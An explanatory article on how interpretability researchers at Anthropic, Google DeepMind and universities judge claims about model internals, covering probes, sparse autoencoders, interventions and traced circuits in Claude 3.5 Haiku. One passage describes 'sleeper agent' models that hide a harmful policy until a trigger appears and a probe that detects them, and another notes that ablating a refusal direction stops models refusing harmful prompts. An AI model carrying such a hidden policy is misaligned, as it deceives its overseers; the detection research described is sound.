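# How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academic researchers decide that an interpretability claim is established

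## What an interpretability claim says and which tools produce it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up a language model but leaves no record of what they do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding a network's mechanisms as the ability to use knowledge of them to predict the network's behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The field has no agreed rule for deciding when someone has reached that understanding, or when there is enough evidence for a single claim about a network's insides.

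Part of the difficulty lies in the statements themselves. Consider the claim "this direction in the model represents harmful intent". A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. These numbers are the activations. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the more of the property it should carry. A researcher who says that such a direction represents harmful intent may mean any of five things:

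1. The activations contain the information. An observer who sees only the numbers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. The model uses the information. Had the activation lain elsewhere along the direction, the model would have behaved differently.
3. A named set of components computes it. The researcher can point to the parts that detect harmful intent and the parts that act on the result.
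4. That account is complete. No other part of the network contributes to the behaviour in a way the account leaves out.
5. Knowing it lets someone do something they could not do otherwise, such as catching harmful requests that slip past every cheaper check.

Researchers often make a stronger claim than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers find only a correlation but report it in causal terms.

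### Reading the activations

Strength 1 needs only a classifier. A linear probe takes an activation x and computes

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers run the model on prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. If w · x + b equals 2 for a new prompt, the estimated probability of harmful intent is about 0.88. The list w is the direction in the claim. Another method, the difference of means, takes less computation because it requires no fitting. Researchers subtract the average activations of the harmless prompts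 from those of the harmful ones.

The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless prompts 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, researchers can calculate it without choosing a cut-off, but they cannot tell from it how many false alarms a working monitor would raise.

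Probes can score very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a hidden harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction in the model's activations from contrasting pairs of text, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The direction picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the data used to build it. They suspected that the activations for triggered and ordinary prompts lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the high score is weak evidence that this particular direction is meaningful.

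Joshi and colleagues, using refusal as their example, accept that a successful probe shows an observer can decode refusal from a layer, but they reject the conclusion that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the later activations and the refusal, and the probe would do just as well in that case.

### Changing the activations

Evidence for strength 2 comes from interventions, in which researchers alter an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Researchers commonly use three kinds.

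Ablation removes something from the model's computation. For a direction v of length 1, it changes the activation x to x − (x · v)v, which has no component along v. Researchers might remove the supposed harm direction and see whether the model now answers a request for a bomb recipe. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. For example, researchers might copy the activation from the bomb request into a run on a request for a cake recipe and see whether the model refuses. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. They could push every activation in the cake request towards "harmful" and see whether the answer changes.

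*HARC* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, summarises a well-known case. Arditi and colleagues took the difference of means between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at a token just after the instruction. Ablating the resulting direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work used the same kind of prompts but read the activations at the last token of the instruction itself, and found a separate direction that tracks whether the request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse. Someone who had only the first direction could have mislabelled it "harmful intent" and cited both successful interventions as evidence.

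*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) measures harm judgments and refusals separately. The researchers add vectors for particular categories of harm to the activations of benign prompts. In one test, they ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm. In the other, they count how often the model refuses a request that it would have carried out without steering. A researcher who claims that a model uses this information therefore also needs to specify what the model uses it for.

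### Naming the components

Strength 3 requires parts that a person can name. Single neurons are poor candidates because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do as long as few features are active at once.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool built on this hypothesis. It is a small second network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

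z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. Designers usually fix the length of these columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D, without making z sparser. Later variants replace the penalty, for instance by keeping only the k largest entries of z.

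Researchers train a probe to find a direction for a concept they have already chosen, whereas an SAE is trained without labels and produces thousands or millions of directions. A person or another model then names each latent after inspecting the texts that activate it. Anthropic's papers often call the latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. An SAE's reconstructions of a model's activations are imperfect. When researchers at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

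After naming latents, researchers can look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a behaviour. In a small example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent accompanied each question. The team traced the drop to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and takes the most information from the token whose key matches best. Harm-detection features in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the queries to weaken the match at the correct answer, so the heads took less information from it. Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, but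 it has the form that strength 3 requires: named parts, a stated interaction between them, and an intervention that follows from the account.

It does not reach strength 4, because some questions still went wrong after the intervention. Either another mechanism was at work or the steering was too imprecise, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure. Saphra and Wiegreffe note in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that some researchers would reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Few published circuits would qualify. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, partly because networks have redundant routes to the same output.

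### Baselines and controls

Strength 5 differs in kind from the other four, because a person can act on information without knowing how the model computes it. The sleeper-agent probe is an example, since a safety monitor only has to raise the alarm. Conversely, a correct circuit may have no practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reasoned that if SAEs will one day serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible on a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts, and an ordinary linear probe did better.

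The probe served there as a baseline, a simpler method that researchers run on the same task to check whether the more elaborate one is worth using. A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that throughout one project, SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers searched hard for a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods achieved similar results even on tasks that had seemed to suit SAEs, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

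A control is a run in which the claimed effect should be absent. It addresses a different worry, that the measurement would have come out much the same if the claim were false. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested language models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, and then explained their answers. It examined whether the computation behind the explanation drew on the expert's cue. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which could not carry information about the cue, reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence for strength 2 came from the procedure.

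A finding can pass its controls but fail against baselines, or the reverse. A latent may track harmful intent under every control but perform worse than a quickly trained probe, and a probe may outperform every rival only because it exploits an accidental pattern in the data. Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different formatting habits, such as ending in brackets, and had to remove these differences before the scores were meaningful. Google DeepMind's team emphasizes baselines most, while the probing literature has emphasized controls since Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks with random labels in 2019. However, many authors call a comparison with random activations a "baseline" even though it functions as a control.

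### No list of true features

Researchers test these claims indirectly because they cannot look up the right answer. They could, in principle, check an X-ray classifier against whether each patient has the disease, but no such record exists for the features of a language model, and it is not certain that one could. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains a canonical set of "true concepts".

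The gap matters most when a method fails to find something. Suppose an SAE yields no latent for harmful intent. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE has worked correctly. But the SAE's dictionary may also be too small, or its training text too narrow. Sharkey and colleagues cite an example of the last problem, in which SAEs trained on general text had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data did. Comparing the two revealed the fault, but such faults usually go undetected.

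Researchers can also test a method on artificial data whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. How far this result applies to real models depends on how closely the artificial features resemble natural ones, which nobody can look up. Joshi and colleagues raise a theoretical obstacle, citing proofs that no unsupervised method can recover the hidden variables behind a set of data without additional assumptions or structure. Several different dictionaries may fit the same activations equally well.

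### Three settings

Researchers have responded to the lack of ground truth in different ways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has relied mainly on detailed case studies backed by interventions, such as the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind's team asks whether a method beats simple alternatives on a measurable task. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Academic researchers in the probing tradition, which developed in language-processing research between about 2016 and 2019, ask for controls that rule out the measuring tool as the source of the result.

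These labels describe tendencies, and Anthropic's approach has changed. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team once aimed above all for a full account of a model's mechanisms and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers also move between groups. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the paper that called for strong baselines, is now at Anthropic and a lead author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which combines case studies with independent checks and a benchmark comparison against baselines. Callum McDougall co-wrote both Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google DeepMind's report on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk explaining the Google DeepMind team's change of course, Nanda listed an Anthropic case study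 first among the influences.

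## Anthropic: many kinds of observation about one feature

Researchers were making detailed cases for single features before Anthropic existed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the method in *Zoom In*, while at OpenAI. Two of them, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, later helped lead Anthropic's interpretability work. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and argued that its neurons typically respond to something a person can understand. Other researchers doubted this, and some thought that image networks respond mainly to texture and that people who reported meaningful neurons had misread them.

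The team chose curves as its main test case because they fall between accepted and disputed features. Most researchers agreed that such networks contain edge detectors, but many were sceptical about detectors for ears, cars or faces.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

These neurons fire when a small region of the image contains a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels. They come in families, and each member responds to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors, and each argument rules out a different mistake.

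In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire more strongly. For these neurons, this reliably produced pictures of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it increased the firing, so the curves themselves must excite the neuron, rather than just appearing alongside the real trigger in photographs. But the method finds only the most extreme stimulus, and a neuron could behave differently on ordinary images.

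Dataset examples address that worry. The photographs that made the neurons fire strongly contained curves in the expected orientation, and those that made them fire moderately tended to contain flawed or tilted curves. If something else had commonly triggered the neurons, it would have appeared in these photographs too. Photographs can still be misleading. Many of the images that most strongly activated one curve detector showed clocks, and someone with no other evidence might have called it a clock detector.

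The researchers drew their own curves, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near their expected orientation, and they did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. These results rule out the possibility that the neurons detect clocks, or simpler shapes that a curve happens to contain. For the joint tuning test, the team rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron gradually stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. Together, the family covered all 360 degrees. Unrelated neurons would be unlikely to show this pattern.

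These four arguments only compare what goes into the neuron with what comes out. The other three use the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares interpreting weights to reading program code in which variables such as "is_curve" and "is_wheel" have no definitions. Researchers have to understand the neurons before they can make sense of the weights between them.

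The fifth argument is based on how the network builds a curve detector, mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with a similar orientation, the positive weights formed a curve. Early detectors excite the later neuron when they find a piece of curve along the expected arc, and inhibit it when the piece has the opposite orientation. The weights therefore implement a procedure for detecting curves. They are also some evidence against triggers that no test image contained, since a second trigger would need its own weights. The researchers saw no sign of a second trigger, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

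The sixth argument is that the network uses the curves it detects. The later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

For the seventh kind of observation, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small replacement for the original neurons, setting all its weights by hand according to their own account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons behaved similarly to the originals on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations. Building the replacement required a more precise explanation than one that only sounded right. The match is approximate, though, and a test on synthetic curves does not show how well the replacement would handle photographs.

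Olah and colleagues concluded from these seven arguments that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientation of curve, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak. They accepted that they had not ruled out a rare trigger. They also did not require all seven arguments for every feature. For a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle, they considered feature visualisation and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument".

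The same methods revealed neurons with no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships between meanings. This problem later led Anthropic to study the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

Olah and colleagues proposed to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about it that could turn out false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They knew that others wanted to judge interpretability with a benchmark or by testing whether explanations help users. They also acknowledged that being this rigorous means making claims about circuits, which cover much less than claims about how a whole model behaves.

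### Why a pattern can be evidence without a number

Much of this evidence consists of pictures and examples. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 note, Olah and Jermyn defend such material as evidence in its own right, though many scientists would regard it as a preliminary to measurement. They think a young field can easily measure the wrong thing, but they do not oppose measurement.

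Olah and Jermyn illustrate the limits of summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. Any number that summarises rich data hides most of it. Mature fields can still use their standard metrics because they have learned what those metrics leave out. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn often see researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it carefully. The error bars don't show whether the metric tracks the property. Anthropic's own team made this mistake when it tried tanh regularisation, a new way of keeping SAE latents sparse. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team discovered they were misleading only when it inspected the latents.

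A second argument is that a single number works well for choosing between a few known theories, as when physicists test general relativity against a named rival, but not for discovering new ones. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and no measurement designed to choose between the listed options would have supplied it. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position because they don't yet know what kinds of thing a network represents. For example, *Zoom In* describes neurons in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of a region has fine detail and the other is smooth. Nobody had thought to look for them, though in hindsight they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A researcher who trained probes only for concepts chosen in advance would never have found them.

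To tell a real pattern from wishful thinking, Olah and Jermyn rely mainly on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that is too complex to be noise and that could not have come from the measuring tool or any other outside source. Robert Hooke's microscope drawings of cells in the 1660s showed far more organisation than chance or a flawed lens could produce. Such evidence is valid even if it is cherry-picked. The cells would still have been real if Hooke had examined hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them. Olah and Jermyn compare the signal of structure to a test of statistical significance in which nobody has specified the pattern beforehand, and they count the curve-shaped weights in InceptionV1 as an example.

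Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. Researchers need to check every other place the structure they see might have come from. In some saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, most of the impressive detail comes from the original image, so it is poor evidence about the network. Olah and Jermyn also want researchers to have a principled reason for trusting their instrument, as one has with a magnifying glass.

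On this account, pointing at a striking pattern and naming it would not be enough to establish a claim. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could agree there is something in the curve weights but disagree about how to interpret it. The dispute over a claim such as "this direction represents harmful intent" is mostly about interpretation, so the interpretation needs its own evidence.

### The Arabic-script latent

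Outside sources of structure are harder to identify with an SAE, because the examples that activate a latent depend on the text, the model and the SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's first long study of SAE latents, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these three influences. They trained a language model with a single layer containing 512 neurons, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on those neurons' activations. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. The team set out to show that this latent fired almost only on such text, that it fired on most such text, that it affected the output appropriately, that no neuron was equivalent to it, and that a similar latent appeared in another model.

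To test the first two claims over millions of tokens, the researchers needed an automatic way to recognise Arabic script. They scored each string of text s with a log-likelihood ratio:

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

This compares how probable the string is in Arabic-script text with how probable it is in the training data as a whole. Bayes' rule gives P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic). Substituting this makes P(s) cancel:

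score(s) = log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

The denominator is the share of Arabic script in the data. To estimate the numerator, P(Arabic | s), the researchers relied on Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters, which keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks. They set the probability to 1 if every character in s comes from those blocks, and to one in ten billion otherwise. Taking the share as 0.13%, an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6 with natural logarithms, and a string with any other character scores about −16.4. Some tokens hold only a fragment of a character, so for these the team checked how often the fragment occurred in Arabic script. Because a latent may also respond to the preceding text, they gave each token the highest score of any string ending with it.

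This score, which the paper calls a proxy, makes specificity easy to measure. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, but the latent could still have a second meaning at low activations. Bricken and colleagues gave more weight to high activations because, in a model this small, a larger activation has a proportionally larger effect on the output. Some of the apparent errors may come from the proxy, which counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic.

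Sensitivity was weaker. The latent did not fire on several instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and when a character took up two tokens, it usually fired only on the second. The correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Other latents fired on the tokens it missed, so the model's response to Arabic script is spread over several latents, and "the Arabic-script latent" is shorthand for the most active one.

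The team next tested the latent's effect on the model's outputs. This evidence carries special weight because the SAE was trained only on activations, so a latent might reflect a pattern in the text that the model ignores. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The team calculated how the latent would change each logit and found that it raised those of tokens used to write Arabic. They then ablated the latent in real passages, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The only tokens it became better at predicting were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the list. The continuation changed in a way consistent with their interpretation.

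The researchers checked whether the SAE had merely picked out a neuron that already responded to Arabic script. They searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one containing Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would probably have missed the response to Arabic script.

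For the last claim, the team trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained a second SAE on that model. One of its latents correlated at 0.91 with the original latent across the same tokens, but the two latents' effects on the logits correlated at only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues attribute the difference to small, accidental effects on tokens that were already unlikely. When they weighted the effects by which tokens actually came next, matching latents generally agreed much better. The result shows that the latent isn't a fluke of one training run, but because both models learned from the same text, it doesn't show whether the latent reflects something about models or something about that text.

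The closer inspection also found, unexpectedly, that three latents responded to base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded its examples and found readable text. An SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for all base64, so what counts as one feature depends partly on how many latents the SAE has.

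### Ratings and scores for the other latents

In addition to selected examples, Bricken and colleagues reported ratings of a random set of latents and neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated them without being told which were which. Earlier work had focused on the examples that activate a neuron most, which can make a neuron with several meanings look as if it had one. Jermyn therefore rated 412 groups of examples from 162 latents and neurons, covering the whole range of activation. Explanations scored higher on the 14-point scale if they were confident, specific and consistent with both the activating text and the effect on the logits. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. This large gap rests on the judgment of one person, who had helped write the scale.

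To cover more latents, the team had Claude write an explanation of each one from a set of examples. In a separate session, Claude used only that explanation to predict the latent's activations on new text. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the latent would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

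One result supports the warning about metrics. The team shuffled the model's weights, destroying what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The latents from this SAE had a higher median score on the activation test than those from the original model. Many of them fired on a single token wherever it appeared, which is trivial to explain. Human raters, who also considered the latents' effect on outputs, preferred those from the original model.

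The researchers also measured how much of the layer's effect the whole dictionary captured. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer's contribution, so they reported that the latents recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. They warned that this figure probably overstates how much the SAE captures, because a model with a layer removed is a very weak comparison. A model trained from scratch with a much smaller layer could reach similar percentages.

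Neel Nanda, then commenting as an outside researcher, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. But more than half of the latents hardly ever fired. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, and Nanda could not work out what it meant.

### What counts as enough

Researchers in this tradition have no fixed threshold for accepting a claim about a feature. They accept one when several kinds of observation agree, each could have contradicted the claim, and no more ordinary explanation accounts for them all. They also hold some findings to a lower standard and say so. In its *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, for example, Anthropic asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

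The evidence for the Arabic-script latent comfortably reaches strengths 1 and 2, showing that the activations contain the information and that the model uses it to predict text. The curve detectors come close to strength 3, since the researchers could name the parts that compute the curve and rebuild them. *Towards Monosemanticity* does not explain how the model recognises Arabic, and tracing how latents act on one another in larger models came later, with attribution graphs. Neither study reaches strength 4, because the curve-detector work left small weights unexplained and *Towards Monosemanticity* left some of the loss unrecovered. Strength 5 was not the aim. The proxy for the Arabic latent relies on the fact that a few lines of code can detect Arabic script without any model.

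The need for a proxy also limits where the method can be used. Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the four cases they studied in detail (Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64) because each has a recognisable set of characters. They could not easily write a proxy for text about fantasy games, and one for harmful intent would be harder still. For most of the other latents they had only the ratings and automated scores, and they said they were "wandering in the dark" when it came to recognising good features in general.

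## Anthropic: a traced circuit tested by intervention

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that trace how latents act on one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the second paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to behaviours such as recalling facts, refusing requests and writing rhymes. In both papers, a traced circuit is only a hypothesis until the researchers have changed activations in Claude itself and seen the effects they predicted.

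### Building the graph

At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are banks of neurons, process the information at a single token and add the result. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs that is easier to interpret.

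This substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its latents stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the latents aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

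aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

Training sets the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU turns every number below a threshold into zero. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents. An average of 235 are active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

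Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for a smaller, 18-layer model. To leave out trivial cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time.

A substitute that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each earlier token, and hold these attention patterns fixed in the substitute. They also fix the factors that rescale the residual stream, and add error terms for the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs. The error terms guarantee that the corrected version, called the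 local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly, so this match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

Fixing the attention patterns has a mathematical benefit. The input to each latent is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, prompt tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes between them. For example, if a "Texas" latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" latent, it adds 1.5 to that latent's input. The attribution graph shows each latent, token, error term and possible output as a node, and each contribution as an arrow.

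Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and removes those with the least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then read example texts for the remaining latents, label them, and group related ones by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge this.

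Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to promote "Austin". A direct path also links "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

### Testing the graph in Claude

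The graph describes the substitute, and Claude might work differently, so the researchers intervened on Claude itself. They settled their labels and groups before measuring the results. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

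Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct arrow, such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas", because the graph and the intervention use the same fixed weights. The real test is whether the change in "Texas" then affects later latents and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

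The researchers also had considerable freedom in choosing their interventions. Setting latents to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative multiples of the original values instead. When they activated latents that had been inactive, they often used values well above the normal range. Ameisen and colleagues call these choices somewhat ad hoc. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get than if they had fixed the settings in advance.

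### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In the best-known case, Claude was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues eventually claimed that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit" before writing it, and wrote towards that word. Claude produces one token at a time, so it could instead have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, which is what they had expected to find.

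Anthropic's researchers traced the graph backwards from the word "rabbit". Several of the most important latents were active on the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. Latents for the closing sound of "grab it" activated latents for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents then contributed to the final word.

The team tested this account in several ways:

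- They suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the newline. Claude rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit".
- They suppressed both candidates and added a "green" latent from another poem, repeating this at each token in turn. Only at the newline did it change the probability of the final word. Improvisation would not explain this, since the latents would then matter at the end of the line.
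- They traced a second graph from the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" latents promoted latents that come before comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording at this point to suit "habit".
- They let Claude write the whole line again after each intervention, taking 500 samples per experiment. The structure of the line changed to lead up to the new final word.

These results come from one couplet, so the team also added the "rabbit" and "green" latents to a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, the first line ended in "gentle light" and Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. In another, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". The latents at the newline therefore strongly influence how a line ends, even when this breaks the rhyme,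 and they may represent a meaning as well as a particular word.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how often Claude plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They leave open whether Claude improvised the others or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word. The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and that this choice shapes the line, but not the claim that it always writes rhymes this way.

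### What the 2025 method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as "existence proofs" that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts, and call them a sample biased by the limits of their tools. They believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not register their predictions beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

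The missing attention computation is a serious gap. A graph shows what information attention heads moved between tokens, but not why they moved it. When Claude correctly chose 1945 from three lettered options as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that was active on the correct option. It did not explain the interesting part, how Claude had identified that option as correct. The multiple-choice study in *Circuits Updates* attempted to trace this kind of computation.

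Error terms can hide just as much. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one example, Claude refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. For a more typical prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph from the 18-layer model in which latents supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt.

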